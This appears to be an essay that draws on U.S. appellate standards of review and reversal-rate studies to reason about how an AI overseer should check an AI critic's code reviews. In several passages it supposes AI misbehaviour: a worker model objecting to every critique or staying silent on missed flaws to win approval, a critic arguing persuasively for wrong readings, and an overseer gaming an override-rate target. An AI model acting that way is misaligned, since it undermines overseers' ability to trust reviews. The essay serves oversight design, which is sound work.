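The third reason is the time and effort that repeated work takes. White thought that repeating the trial judge's work would add very little accuracy and take a huge amount of judges' time. It would also force the parties, who had already put their energies into persuading one judge, to persuade three more. A company can run a second AI critic without paying for another engineer's time, but if it is a copy of the first, it will tend to make the same mistakes. The reason not to repeat the work may then be that the repetition adds little, even though it is cheap. When the final reviewer is a human, White's argument about time still applies in full, because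 repeating the critics' work would take up that person's time.

Elias objected to courts using deference to control their workload. If there are too many appeals, she argued, the legislature should limit them openly, for example by requiring permission to appeal, rather than leave appeals judges to quietly let mistakes stand. A company could follow the same principle by stating which of a critic's findings nobody will check. Otherwise an overloaded overseer may approve findings it has barely read, and engineers who rely on its approval will think someone has reviewed them.

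White's last reason was finality. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that a trial should be the "main event" rather than a "tryout on the road". People need disputes to end so that they can get on with their lives. Before a release, a company has less to gain from treating a critic's report as final, because reopening it causes only some delay. If reviews might otherwise continue indefinitely, the company can set a deadline without presuming that the critic is right.

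A reviewer who rejects deference still needs a rule for cases they cannot decide. Elias would let the trial judge's decision stand, because the side that appeals must show that the decision was wrong. This rule assigns the burden of proof, and an overseer could adopt it without trusting the critic more than itself. When the overseer and the critic can read the same text, the best reason for actual deference is a measured record of the critic being right more often.

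### Why appeals judges decide the law afresh

A trial judge may also have relevant experience of the law, but appeals judges do not defer to it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), a Rhode Island college had asked a nursing student, Sharon Russell, to leave because she had not kept a signed agreement to lose weight. She sued for breach of contract. Rhode Island's highest court had allowed someone who kept most of a contract to enforce it, but only in cases about construction work, and the outcome depended on whether the same rule applied to Russell.

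The federal trial judge predicted that the state court would extend the rule to education. He had been a state judge for eighteen and a half years and said he had "a feel" for what that court would do. A jury then sided with Russell, and the appeals court deferred to the judge's reading of state law. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have decided the legal question for itself. When the case came back, the appeals court reinstated its earlier decision, so Russell still won.

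One reason the justices gave, as in *Ornelas*, was consistency: trial judges in the same state should not apply different versions of its law. Another was that appeals courts are well equipped to decide legal questions, because they can concentrate on those questions, they receive fuller legal arguments than the trial judge did, and several judges discuss each case.

Oldfather doubts that these advantages hold for every legal question in every case. Caseloads have risen sharply over the past half century, so appeals judges have less time for careful thought. They may also lack the expertise a question requires, or hear poor arguments from the parties. Because their rulings become precedents, an unusual case can lead them to announce a rule that works badly in ordinary ones.

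He argues that no single reason justifies fresh review of every legal question, though several reasons together might justify it as a general rule. Courts already avoid some hard questions or issue "unpublished" opinions that set no precedent. He would consider letting them defer openly when a question is new and they have reason to think they are in a worse position to make law.

The case for fresh review by an overseer is similarly mixed. If several critics read the same specification differently, someone above them has to choose one reading. But if the company uses copies of one critic, they may already agree, and the danger is that they share the same misreading. The overseer usually has less time than the critic. A panel of overseers could discuss the question, though copies of a single model would differ from one another much less than three judges would.

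Oldfather's worry about bad precedents suggests a way to limit their effect. Suppose the overseer must decide today whether "authorised staff" in the payments specification requires a role check in the program. It could decide for this release only and leave the general rule to a human. A mistaken reading would then affect only this release and not every later one.

### A loudspeaker review and the cost of mistakes

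Appeals judges sometimes look closely at facts because a mistake would do unusual harm. *Bose* is the main example. In May 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901, an unconventional loudspeaker, and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued the publisher. After a 19-day trial, the judge found that the sound had only moved back and forth along the wall between the speakers, so the sentence was false.

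To win, Bose also had to prove "actual malice", which American law requires of public figures to protect free speech. The judge had classed the company as a public figure, so it had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the magazine knew the sentence was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

The engineer who supervised the test, Arnold Seligson, testified that by "about the room" he had meant along the wall. The judge did not believe him. He reasoned that Seligson was intelligent and knew what "about" meant, so he must have known the sentence was inaccurate when he wrote it. Bose won about $115,000.

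The appeals court independently examined the evidence of what Seligson knew in 1970, even though this sounds like a question of fact and the trial judge had watched him testify for almost six days. It found no clear proof of actual malice, and the U.S. Supreme Court approved. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that on some largely factual questions, the impact on future cases and conduct is too great to leave the final decision to the trial court. If courts punished ordinary mistakes, writers would censor themselves.

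The review was narrower than a new trial. Judges had to reassess only the evidence about actual malice, and they could still defer to the trial judge on which witnesses to believe. Stevens accepted all the purely factual findings but rejected the inference from them to actual malice. He reasoned that Seligson had made a mistake and then refused to admit it, and that Seligson's poor excuse at the trial did not show what he had realised years earlier.

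The same caution would help when a critic questions a worker model about a bug. If the worker gives an implausible explanation, the critic may report that the worker inserted the bug knowingly. By Stevens's reasoning, an overseer could accept that the explanation is false and still ask for separate evidence about how the bug got there.

Independent review does not always favour the publisher. In a 1989 libel case against a newspaper, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the whole record and agreed that the newspaper had acted with actual malice. The choice of standard may not have decided *Bose*, since Stevens thought the finding might have failed even clear-error review. Redish and Gohl write in *The Wandering Doctrine of Constitutional Fact* that courts have never adequately explained the wider practice of reviewing facts afresh when a constitutional claim depends on them.

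High stakes alone do not make a reviewer's answer more reliable. If the overseer is right 70% of the time and the critic 90%, replacing the critic's answer with the overseer's makes an important decision more likely to be wrong. *Bose* avoids this problem partly because its review works only in the speaker's favor. A public figure keeps an award only if the trial court finds actual malice and the appeals judges independently agree.

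A company could similarly release a program only if the critic and the overseer both pass it. With the same illustrative figures, and if their mistakes are independent, the chances of release would be:

| | Critic alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed program | 10% | 3% |
| Sound program | 90% | 63% |

Requiring agreement stops most of the flawed programs that the critic would have passed, but it also blocks many more sound ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a program that handles refunds but not for one that changes the colour of a button.

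### Forty years of deferring to agencies on law

For forty years, American courts also deferred to federal agencies on questions of law, which they refuse to do for trial judges. The practice is named after *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single source, and the dispute was whether the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act allowed this.

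The Supreme Court upheld the agency's reading using a two-step test. Judges first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question, and if so, they followed its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if they would have chosen another. The justices reasoned that filling gaps in a statute involves policy, that the subject was complex, and that an agency answers to the public through the president.

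The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had required some herring boats to pay for observers who collect data at sea. The agency estimated that an observer could cost up to $710 a day and reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20%. The fisheries statute provided for such payments in certain other cases but did not mention herring. One appeals court thought this left some doubt about what Congress intended, so it deferred to the agency.

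Six justices overruled *Chevron* without deciding whether the herring rule was lawful. Chief Justice John Roberts relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute that requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". The Act requires courts to defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but has no such requirement for questions of law. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the Act does not expressly require fresh review either. Roberts conceded this, but thought Congress had no need to spell out what courts had always done.

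His other reasons do not depend on that statute. A gap in a law may be an accident, so it does not show that Congress wanted the agency to fill it. An agency may be expert in fish but have no special skill at resolving ambiguous statutes, which is what courts do. Deference is least appropriate when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own power. After forty years, judges still had no workable definition of "ambiguous", although the whole method depended on it.

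Judges may still learn from an agency's reading of a statute. Under a 1944 case that Roberts endorsed, the weight of that reading depends on how thorough the agency was, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Congress can also expressly give an agency some discretion. The courts then decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has reasoned properly within them.

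A specialist critic resembles an agency here. It may have a good record of finding missing role checks and still read specifications badly, and a gap in the specification does not authorise it to invent a requirement. The overseer should be most careful when an unclear instruction concerns the critic's own powers, such as whether it may approve a release without asking a human.

An overseer that is weaker than the critic runs more risk by giving weight to a persuasive reading, because a capable critic may argue well for a wrong answer. Consistency is easier to check, because the overseer can look up how the critic read the same sentence in earlier reviews and ask about any change. However, a critic that always makes the same mistake would pass this test.

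A company that wants the critic to use its own judgement can say so in advance. For example, it could let the critic decide how urgently engineers must fix any flaw whose potential cost is below $1,000. The overseer would then accept any reasonable choice about urgency but would check for itself that the flaw falls under the limit.

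## What reversal rates show about appellate review

The usual evidence of how judges apply the standards of review is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that they overturn. The similar figure for an AI overseer is its override rate, the share of the critic's findings that it rejects. Reversal rates depend on much besides how often lower courts get things wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about treating either rate as a measure of error at the lower level.

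### Federal appeals in the year to September 2025

The U.S. federal appeals courts decided 24,318 appeals and other matters on the merits in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts. They reversed 7.9%, leaving out about 2,600 matters that were not ordinary appeals. The rate varied with the kind of case:

| Kind of case | Decided on the merits | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, between private parties | 5,602 | 11.5% |
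| Civil, involving the federal government | 1,363 | 11.4% |
| Criminal | 6,962 | 7.5% |
| Appeals from federal agencies | 2,454 | 6.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 648 | 4.3% |

The unusually low reversal rate in bankruptcy appeals is due to one court. The Second Circuit decided 417 of the 648 appeals and reversed only one. The other circuits together reversed 27 of 231, or 11.7%, about the same rate as in private civil cases.

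A single court also distorts the criminal figure, this time upwards. The appeals court for the District of Columbia reversed 153 of its 176 criminal cases, or 87%. Without that court, the national rate would be 5.4%. The official table lists no reasons, but the likely cause is President Trump's January 2025 clemency for people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, whom federal prosecutors had pursued in Washington. If a defendant is pardoned during an appeal, the appeals court can throw out the conviction because there is no longer a live dispute, whether or not the trial judge made a mistake.

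Something similar could happen to a critic. Suppose it correctly reports that the refund function lacks a role check, but the company then drops refunds from the release, so the overseer closes the report without acting on it. If the log recorded this as an override, an accurate critic would look worse.

Reversal rates also depend on what people count. The official figures treat a decision that appeals judges partly overturn as affirmed. In *A Study of Appellate Reversals*, Judge Newman (1992) instead counted every ruling in which his own court, the Second Circuit, changed a trial court's decision in any way or sent it back. In the two years to June 1991, it did so in 491 of 2,025 rulings, or 24%. The official rate for about the same period was 12%. Newman also counted rulings rather than cases and left out appeals that came directly from agencies. He could not fully explain the rest of the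 gap.

The critique of the payments program raises the same problem. If the overseer accepts that the role check is missing but decides that the flaw does not have to block the release, it has rejected one of three claims. A company could record this as one override out of three, one out of one, or no override.

Newman began his study after a trial judge told him that a national reversal rate of about 14% proved something was seriously wrong. Either trial judges were making too many mistakes, or appeals judges were overturning too many sound decisions. Newman replied that both groups might be doing well and simply disagreeing on close questions. To find out, he sorted the reversals by their reasons:

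- 153 concerned the meaning of a written text, such as a statute or contract.
- 59 sent the case back for more findings.
- 58 revived a case that the trial judge had decided without a trial.
- 7 overturned a finding of fact as clearly erroneous.

He concluded that most of the reversals came from reasonable disagreements about the law, though he admitted that he was not impartial. The last figure could mean that trial judges rarely make bad mistakes about facts or that the clear-error standard lets most of their mistakes stand, and a count of reversals doesn't show which.

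The Supreme Court overturns a far larger share of the cases it reviews. Its reversal rate was 73.1% in the first six years under Chief Justice Roberts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Towards a Better Measure and Understanding Of U.S. Supreme Court Review*. The justices often choose a case to settle a conflict between appeals courts, at least one of which must be mistaken, and they have little reason to use one of their few hearings on a decision they think is right. The rate therefore doesn't show how often appeals courts are wrong across all their cases. At that rate, the justices would have reversed about 53 of the 73 cases they heard in the term that began in October 2024, and those reversals would equal 1.4% of the term's filings.

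When the Supreme Court settles a conflict between appeals courts by reversing one, it often agrees with another. Bloomberg Law therefore proposes comparing the justices' reasoning with the appeals courts' reasoning instead of looking only at who won. It concludes that the Supreme Court disagrees with appeals courts less than people usually assume.

### What the losing side knows

Ordinary appeals courts cannot choose their cases, but the losing side in each trial can choose whether to appeal. During Newman's two years, the trial courts below the Second Circuit closed 38,681 cases, so the 491 reversals were only about 1% of the total. He thought "some sort of a market" was at work, because people accepted most decisions and appealed only when they had a reasonable chance of winning.

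The economist Steven Shavell developed this idea in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). A losing party often has a good idea of whether the trial court made a mistake, because it knows the dispute and sat through the trial. Courts lack this information but can benefit from it if appeals cost something and judges are more likely to reverse wrong decisions than correct ones.

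Suppose $100,000 is at stake and an appeal costs $20,000. If the decision is wrong, the appeals judges will reverse it 60% of the time, so an appeal is worth $60,000 on average and the losing party should bring it. If the decision is correct, they will reverse it only 5% of the time, so an appeal is worth $5,000 on average and the losing party should give up. When losing parties know whether the decision was correct, they appeal only the wrong ones. Correcting mistakes this way can be cheaper than making every trial more thorough, because only the wrongly decided cases get the extra work.

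Letting the losing side choose which decisions to appeal helps courts find mistakes even when parties often misjudge their chances. Imagine that trial judges make 1,000 decisions and get 50 wrong. The losing side appeals 40 of the 50 wrong decisions and 40 of the 950 correct ones. Half of the 80 appealed decisions are then wrong, whereas 80 decisions picked at random would include only four wrong ones on average. An appeals court that never erred would reverse half of the decisions it reviewed, even though trial judges had been wrong only 5% of the time.

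Federal appeals courts reverse far less than half of the decisions appealed to them. Losing parties may be too optimistic about their chances, and some have little to lose by appealing. The standards of review also require judges to let some mistakes stand. We can't tell from the reversal rate how much each of these factors contributes to it.

A related theory, by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, predicts that each side should win about half of decided cases, because parties settle the cases with predictable results. Storm (2009), in *The Standard of Review Does Matter*, points out that federal appeals courts actually uphold more than 80% of decisions. But part of the theory still matters for any study of standards of review, because parties who know that judges will defer may not bring an appeal that they would have brought under fresh review. The standard could then change which cases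 reach the court without changing the share that the court reverses.

An overseer has no comparable source of information if nobody can object to a critique. In the payments case, the worker model wrote the change and may have located a role check that runs before the refund function. It could point the overseer to the relevant lines, which might settle a dispute that the forty lines cannot. This is an inference from Shavell's argument about people and courts, and applying it to models is difficult because objecting takes them almost no effort. A worker trained to get its work approved may object to every report, and its objections would then no longer help the overseer find the critic's mistakes. A company could give the worker some reason to be selective by limiting how many objections it can make for each release.

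Allowing objections would not expose the flaws that a critic misses. When the critic wrongly passes a program, the worker has no reason to object, because its training rewards that result. The customers and shop owners who may lose money do not know that the review took place. Courts have a similar gap. The government may not appeal a not-guilty verdict, so appeals do not show how often juries wrongly acquit. The overseer would have to look for missed flaws itself, for example by checking a random sample of programs afresh.

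### Whether the stated standard changes the result

Many lawyers believe that the standard of review largely decides an appeal. *Law, Fact, and Discretion in the Federal Courts* (Anderson, 2012) quotes a federal judge who wrote that the standard "more often than not determines the outcome". Sceptics suspect that judges decide the case first and then describe their decision in the language of the standard.

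Storm tested the question in Illinois. He examined 1,204 published opinions in civil appeals from 2005 to 2007, which decided 1,539 separate issues. For each issue, he recorded which standard of review the judges said they were applying and whether they upheld the lower court's decision. He did not check whether the standard was the correct one.

| Standard the judges named | Usual subject in Illinois | Decisions upheld |
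|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | Questions of law | 63% |
| Clear error | An agency's answers to mixed questions | 62% |
| Manifest weight of the evidence | A trial court's findings of fact | 73% |
| Abuse of discretion | Choices left to the trial judge | 77% |

The clear-error figure is unreliable because it comes from only 37 decisions. The other reversal rates fall as deference increases, as expected, but the gap between the rates for the least and most deferential standards is only 14 percentage points. Illinois judges have described review for abuse of discretion as "next to no review at all", yet they overturned 23% of the decisions they reviewed that way. Storm thinks they apply the standard too broadly, including to rulings that are really about law. He estimates that they would uphold well over 90% of purely procedural choices.

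These figures do not isolate the effect of the standard, because each standard applies to a different kind of question. Trial judges may make more mistakes about difficult statutes than about deadlines. Published opinions are also unusual. They made up only about 12% of the Illinois court's civil decisions in those years. In Newman's study, 46% of published opinions changed the trial court's decision, compared with 3% of unpublished orders.

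An informal count by the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points in the same direction as Storm's. It combined broad searches of five years of decisions with a close reading of three months' worth, and found that appeals under fresh review were "nearly 20% more likely" to end in reversal. The blog does not give the number of cases or specify whether the 20% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If judges reversed 10% of decisions under the deferential standards, the rate under fresh review could be about 12% or about 30%.

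A better test would keep the question the same and change only the standard. Texas came close to this. Its highest criminal court created a standard in 1996 for deciding whether the evidence was strong enough to support a guilty verdict, loosened it in 2004, and tightened it again in 2006. *The Meaning, Measure, and Misuse of Standards of Review* (Peters, 2009) covers 7,895 decisions by the lower appeals courts in which defendants had raised this question.

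| Standard introduced | When judges could reverse | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | The verdict was clearly wrong in light of the overwhelming weight of the evidence | 4,231 | 29 (0.69%) |
| 2004 | The evidence favoured guilt but was still too weak to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, or the contrary evidence was too strong | 2,273 | 15 (0.66%) |
| 2006 | The great weight of the evidence contradicted the verdict | 1,267 | 4 (0.32%) |

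The reversal rate hardly changed under the 2004 standard, although critics had warned that the standard would let judges reverse almost at will. Peters concludes that judges copied the new wording into their decisions but reviewed cases as they had before. In 229 of the decisions, they did not even use the current standard.

Peters's figures are also consistent with judges having become more willing to reverse under the 2004 standard, even though the reversal rate stayed flat. She found 29 reversals in the roughly eight years of the 1996 standard, or between three and four a year, and 15 in the little over two years of the 2004 standard, or six or seven a year. The number of appeals a year also nearly doubled. If the looser standard encouraged defendants with weaker cases to appeal, that would have held the rate down. But the counts are small, and later decisions may have been easier for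 her to find.

Which court heard the case seems to have mattered more than the wording. The court in Waco reversed 2.6% of the verdicts it reviewed, while three other courts reversed none in twelve years. Judges also had a reason to avoid reversing, because the highest criminal court overturned nearly 30% of the reversals. When those cases came back, the lower courts upheld the verdict every time.

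Peters's California figures look quite different from her Texas ones. She studied 241 California opinions about whether a trial judge should have removed a lawyer from a case. Appeals judges reversed 62.5% of the decisions they reviewed afresh and 34% of those they reviewed for abuse of discretion. The Sixth Circuit blog nonetheless cites studies of both states as evidence that a change of standard often has no effect.

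That gap could arise even if the standard had no influence, because judges may choose fresh review when they already intend to reverse. In 1999, California's highest court allowed fresh review of these decisions when the facts were undisputed and the trial judge had ruled on a point of law. Only two opinions in Peters's collection used fresh review before then, but 21 did afterwards. She argues that some judges stretched the new rule to get the result they wanted. One court justified fresh review of disputed facts by saying the facts were too unusual for the trial judge's ruling to count as a routine exercise of discretion.

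The same could happen with an AI overseer that chooses its standard after reading a critique. It could call a claim factual when it agrees and interpretive when it does not. A company could prevent this by having someone else classify the claim before the overseer judges it.

In *Changing Standards of Review*, Dobbins (2016) argues that new wording is unlikely to change reversal rates unless judges also change how they understand their role. Patent law provides a small example. For years the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reviewed afresh a trial judge's whole interpretation of a patent claim, the part of a patent that defines what the inventor owns. In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), the Supreme Court required the Federal Circuit to review the underlying findings of fact for clear error, but the meaning of the claim remained a question of law.

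The case concerned a multiple sclerosis drug whose patent specified a "molecular weight" without saying which of several ways to calculate it. The trial judge believed the patent owner's expert and upheld the claim, but the Federal Circuit found it too indefinite to be valid. When the Supreme Court sent the case back under the new standard, the Federal Circuit accepted the judge's factual finding. It again held the claim invalid because deferring on a fact changes the result only if the answer depends on that fact, and this finding did not settle what the words meant.

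Comparing reversal rates before and after *Teva* would not by itself show how much the ruling mattered, because parties who expect deference on facts may drop some appeals and present others as disputes about law. The rates researchers find can also vary with how they design their studies. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) examines this variation, with studies of claim interpretation as one of its main examples.

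### A flood of immigration appeals

The clearest evidence about what affects reversal rates comes from a change in workload. Judges had suspected for years that heavy caseloads made them more deferential. Judge John Gibbons pointed out that reversal rates had been falling while caseloads grew. But the additional appeals might have been weaker, which would have lowered the rate even if judges had reviewed every case as closely as before.

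*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examines an episode in which the workload rose for reasons unrelated to the appeals being studied. In February 2002, after the attacks of September 11, the U.S. attorney general promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, began letting a single member decide most cases, often without giving reasons. The board doubled its output, and people facing deportation challenged a larger share of its decisions.

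These challenges go straight from the agency to a federal appeals court. Which court hears a challenge depends on where an immigration judge first handled the case. About three-quarters of the people involved had been in areas covered by the Second Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth, which includes California. The caseloads of both courts rose by more than 40%, while the other circuits had much smaller increases. One Ninth Circuit judge recalled getting 14,000 more cases "overnight".

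Huang studied civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, injuries and copyright, rather than the immigration cases themselves. The surge could not have affected the civil cases at trial, because the immigration cases never passed through the trial courts. He excluded criminal and prisoner cases because recent changes in the law could have altered their reversal rates.

He then compared the change in the two circuits that had the surge with the change in nine others, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If a national event had made all appeals judges more deferential, reversals would have fallen in every circuit. The comparison would have removed that shared change, leaving only the extra change in the two circuits.

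From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%, counting partial reversals and remands. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the extra cases had lowered the rate in each circuit by about four percentage points, or roughly a third. Rates in the other circuits stayed fairly flat.

Huang also checked whether the fall came from more people appealing without lawyers. When he left those cases out, the fall was slightly larger, at 4.5 to 5.1 points. When he also removed cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers might have been distracted by the immigration cases, the estimates ranged from 3.6 to 6.7 points. The number of civil appeals had declined smoothly in all the circuits, so there was no sign of a sudden influx of weak ones.

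An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit provided another check. By spring 1998, five of its thirteen judgeships were vacant because the Senate had not confirmed replacements. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up and rebounded after four new judges arrived later that year. Politics is unlikely to explain this pattern, since the departures and the arrivals both increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents, yet reversals fell and then rose. A change in the official standards is also unlikely to explain it, because the courts would have had to tighten and then loosen them within about two years.

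Huang calls the result a possible "silent split", in which two courts can quote the same standard but apply it with different strictness because one is busier. The Supreme Court looks for conflicts in what appeals courts write, so it would probably miss this one. Someone who lost a trial in New York during the surge may have had a worse chance on appeal than someone who lost a similar trial in Philadelphia, and neither court would mention the reason in its opinions.

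The study does not identify how the workload had its effect. Judges may have had less time to find mistakes, or their staff may have passed them less information. Affirming a decision can also be quicker, because a reversal usually requires a carefully researched opinion. The study also does not establish that the results got worse. Hurried judges who examine a case closely may overturn a correct decision, so deferring more could be a sensible response to having less time. Huang also warns that a similar increase in workload elsewhere might have a larger or smaller effect.

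AI oversight could drift in a similar way, though this is an inference. A company that doubles its output of code may send its overseers twice as many critiques, which would leave human overseers half as long for each one. An AI overseer could review them all, but the company might reduce the computing time for each to save money. In either case, overseers could override the critic less often even though the critic and the written instructions had not changed. A company can test for this more easily than a court can, by giving overseers different amounts of time for the same critiques and comparing what they reject.

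### Reading an overseer's override rate

An override rate combines three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the critic's findings that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong findings that the overseer rejects, and *f* the share of correct findings that it rejects by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Many combinations give the same result. Here are three invented cases in which the overseer rejects 80 of 1,000 findings, an override rate of 8%:

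| | Wrong findings | Wrong findings rejected | Correct findings rejected | Wrong findings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good critic, good overseer | 100 | 62 | 18 | 38 |
| Poor critic, weak overseer | 300 | 66 | 14 | 234 |
| Good critic, overseer that rejects at random | 100 | 8 | 72 | 92 |

A company that sees only the 8% cannot tell these cases apart, although the overseer accepts anywhere from 38 to 234 wrong findings out of the 1,000. To know which case it is in, the company needs the right answer for at least some findings, including ones that the overseer accepted. Even then, it would learn nothing about flaws that the critic never reported.

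A low reversal rate is especially easy to misread, because an overseer that never rejects a critique may have an excellent critic or may have stopped reading the critiques. A high rate is also ambiguous if someone selects which critiques reach the overseer. The Supreme Court overturns most of the decisions it chooses to review. Similarly, a human who sees only the cases in which two critics disagree might overturn half of the reports even though both critics are right nearly all the time.

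The rate is more informative in comparisons. If a company divides similar critiques among its overseers at random, each should receive about the same share of wrong findings. If their override rates then differ widely, the overseers are judging differently, though the rates don't show which of them is judging better. The Texas and California courts may also have judged differently, but each heard its own region's cases, so some of the difference in their reversal rates may have come from the cases. Random assignment would also allow a fair test of two written standards, because nobody could choose the standard to fit the result they wanted.

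If the rate changed suddenly, the company would need to check whether it had changed the critic, the kind of work under review, or the time available for each critique. Recording the reason for every override would help, as it did for Newman. Fifty overrides made because the critic quoted nonexistent code need a different fix from fifty over an ambiguous line in the specification.

Using the reversal rate as a target would make it less useful. Huang notes that courts already track how long judges take to finish their opinions, and that publicising reversals could similarly encourage judges to aim for a particular number. An AI overseer that had to override 8% of a critic's findings could do so by rejecting 8% at random.

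## How much to defer when the reviewer sees only part of the case

In *A Theory of Judicial Deference*, Baker and Kornhauser (2015) calculated how often an appeals court that sees only some of the facts ought to overturn decisions. Reversal rates do not show this. The paper is an unfinished draft, but anyone can check its main result by hand.

Such a court will uphold some decisions by biased judges if it accepts all trial judges' decisions, but if it decides every case itself, it ignores evidence that only the trial judge heard. Baker and Kornhauser looked for the amount of deference that leads to the fewest mistakes overall.

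### A contract and a witness

Suppose a customer sues a builder for breach of contract. The trial and appellate courts can both read the contract, so its text is a shared fact. Only the trial judge hears the witnesses describe how the two sides dealt with each other, so their testimony is a local fact.

In the model, the text has a score *x* and the testimony has a score *y*, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores favouring the customer. Every combination of scores is equally likely, so the appeals court can't infer anything about the testimony from the text. The appeals court wants the customer to win if *x* + *y* is at least 1. For example, if the text scores 0.3, the customer needs testimony that scores at least 0.7.

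The trial judge shares this aim with probability *µ*. Otherwise the judge is biased and gives the text too little weight, ruling for the customer if *cx* + *y* is at least (1 + *c*)/2. Here *c* measures how closely the biased judge agrees with the appeals court, from complete agreement when *c* is 1 to ignoring the text when *c* is 0 and ruling for the customer whenever the testimony scores at least 0.5.

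Before the case begins, the appeals court announces a range of *x*. If the text falls inside the range, the court will accept whatever the trial judge decides. If it falls below the range, the builder wins, and if it falls above, the customer wins, regardless of what the witnesses said.

### Finding the best range

If the text scores 0.3, an appeals court that relied on the text alone would rule for the builder. It would be wrong whenever the testimony scored above 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. For any text score *x* below 0.5, the chance of a mistake is *x*.

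If the court defers instead, it makes a mistake only when the judge is biased and the testimony falls where the two of them disagree. With *c* = 0, that is between 0.5 and 0.7, or 20% of the time. In general, the disagreement covers (1 − *c*)(0.5 − *x*) of cases. Since the judge is biased with probability 1 − *µ*, the chance of a mistake is *k*(0.5 − *x*), where

*k* = (1 − *µ*)(1 − *c*)

So *k* combines how likely the judge is to be biased with how severe the bias would be. It runs from 0, for a judge the court can trust completely, to 1, for a judge who is certain to ignore the text.

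The court should defer when that is the smaller risk, meaning when *k*(0.5 − *x*) is no more than *x*. Solving for *x* gives the lower limit of the range:

*k* / (2(1 + *k*))

The same reasoning applies above 0.5 with the two sides swapped, so the upper limit is 1 minus this number.

The overall error rate is the risk averaged over all values of *x*. If *L* is the lower limit, the cases outside the range contribute *L*² and those inside contribute *k*(0.5 − *L*)². With the best value of *L*, the total is *k*/(4(1 + *k*)). A court that never deferred would be wrong in 1/4 of cases, and one that always deferred would be wrong in *k*/4.

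| | Judge probably sound (*µ* = 0.8, *c* = 0, *k* = 0.2) | Judge certainly biased (*µ* = 0, *c* = 0, *k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best range of *x* | 0.083 to 0.917 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Errors with the best range | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Errors if the court always defers | 5% | 25% |
| Errors if the court never defers | 25% | 25% |

When the judge is probably sound, nearly all the benefit comes from deferring, and the limits on deference prevent fewer than one mistake per hundred cases. The court should still defer in half of all cases even when the judge is certainly biased, because a judge who ignores the contract has heard the witnesses, and their testimony is most of what matters if the contract is unclear.

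A reviewer can be right to defer to a decision that looks wrong. Suppose the text scores only 0.1, so that from the text alone the customer should win 10% of the time, and the judge, who is sound with probability 0.8, rules for the customer. A sound judge would rule this way only after hearing very strong testimony. In 10 out of 100 such cases, the testimony is strong enough that either a sound or a biased judge would rule for the customer. A biased judge would also do so in another 40, and since one judge in five is biased, this adds 8 mistaken rulings. So 10 of the 18 rulings for the customer are correct, or 56%, and the court should defer. If the text scored 0.05, only 36% would be correct, and the court should overturn them.

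A ruling that agrees with the text needs no such check. If the text favours the builder, a biased judge needs less testimony from the customer than the appeals court would before ruling for the customer. If even that judge rules for the builder, the builder should win. So all the mistakes inside the range are rulings against the text. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*, an earlier model of how the Supreme Court chooses cases, finds a similar pattern, in which a conservative higher court leaves conservative decisions alone and reviews some of the liberal ones, at a rate that depends partly on the facts it can see.

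Baker and Kornhauser illustrate their model with *People v. Moore*, a 2013 Illinois case. Police officers testified that they had seen a man drop something into a bush, where they later found a pistol. The man argued on appeal that nobody would be foolish enough to do this near the police, so the officers might be lying. The appeals judges thought people often got rid of weapons this way. The facts they could assess for themselves did not point strongly towards innocence, so they deferred to the trial judge, who had watched the officers testify.

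### When the shared facts matter more

So far the text and the testimony have carried equal weight. Baker and Kornhauser also let the appeals court give the shared fact *a* times as much weight as the local one. The court then wants the customer to win if *ax* + *y* is at least (1 + *a*)/2.

When the text counts three times as much as the testimony (*a* = 3), the customer should win if 3*x* + *y* is at least 2. The customer should therefore lose if the text scores below 1/3 and win if it scores above 2/3, whatever the testimony. If the judge is sound with probability 0.8 and a biased judge ignores the text, the reviewer does best to defer when the text scores between 0.361 and 0.639. That range covers 28% of cases, compared with 83% when the text and testimony have equal weight.

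The limits also prevent many more errors. A court that always deferred, or never did, would now be wrong in 8.3% of cases, compared with 1.4% for a court using the best range. As *a* grows further, the width of the range shrinks towards zero.

Baker and Kornhauser use this result to give the distinction between law and fact a practical meaning. A question of law is one the appeals court can answer correctly without local facts, such as whether a statute lets a seller trademark a colour. A mixed question needs some local facts, and the more it needs, the wider the range should be. This fits the view that the labels "law" and "fact" mark which court is better placed to decide, and it allows for degrees between the two.

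The model also helps explain *Chevron* deference to agencies. An unclear statute is like a contract that scores 0.5, and the agency's expertise is the local fact. But the model takes the value of that expertise as given. If Chief Justice Roberts was right to doubt its value, *a* is large and the range should be narrow.

### What the symbols mean for a critic

Baker and Kornhauser wrote about courts and agencies, so applying their model to AI critics is an inference. Suppose the question is whether a flaw that the critic reports is real:

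- *x* is how strongly the material that both can see supports the report.
- *y* is how strongly the material that only the critic has seen supports it.
- *µ* is the probability that the critic weighs the evidence as the overseer would want.
- *c* is how closely a faulty critic's weighting matches the overseer's.

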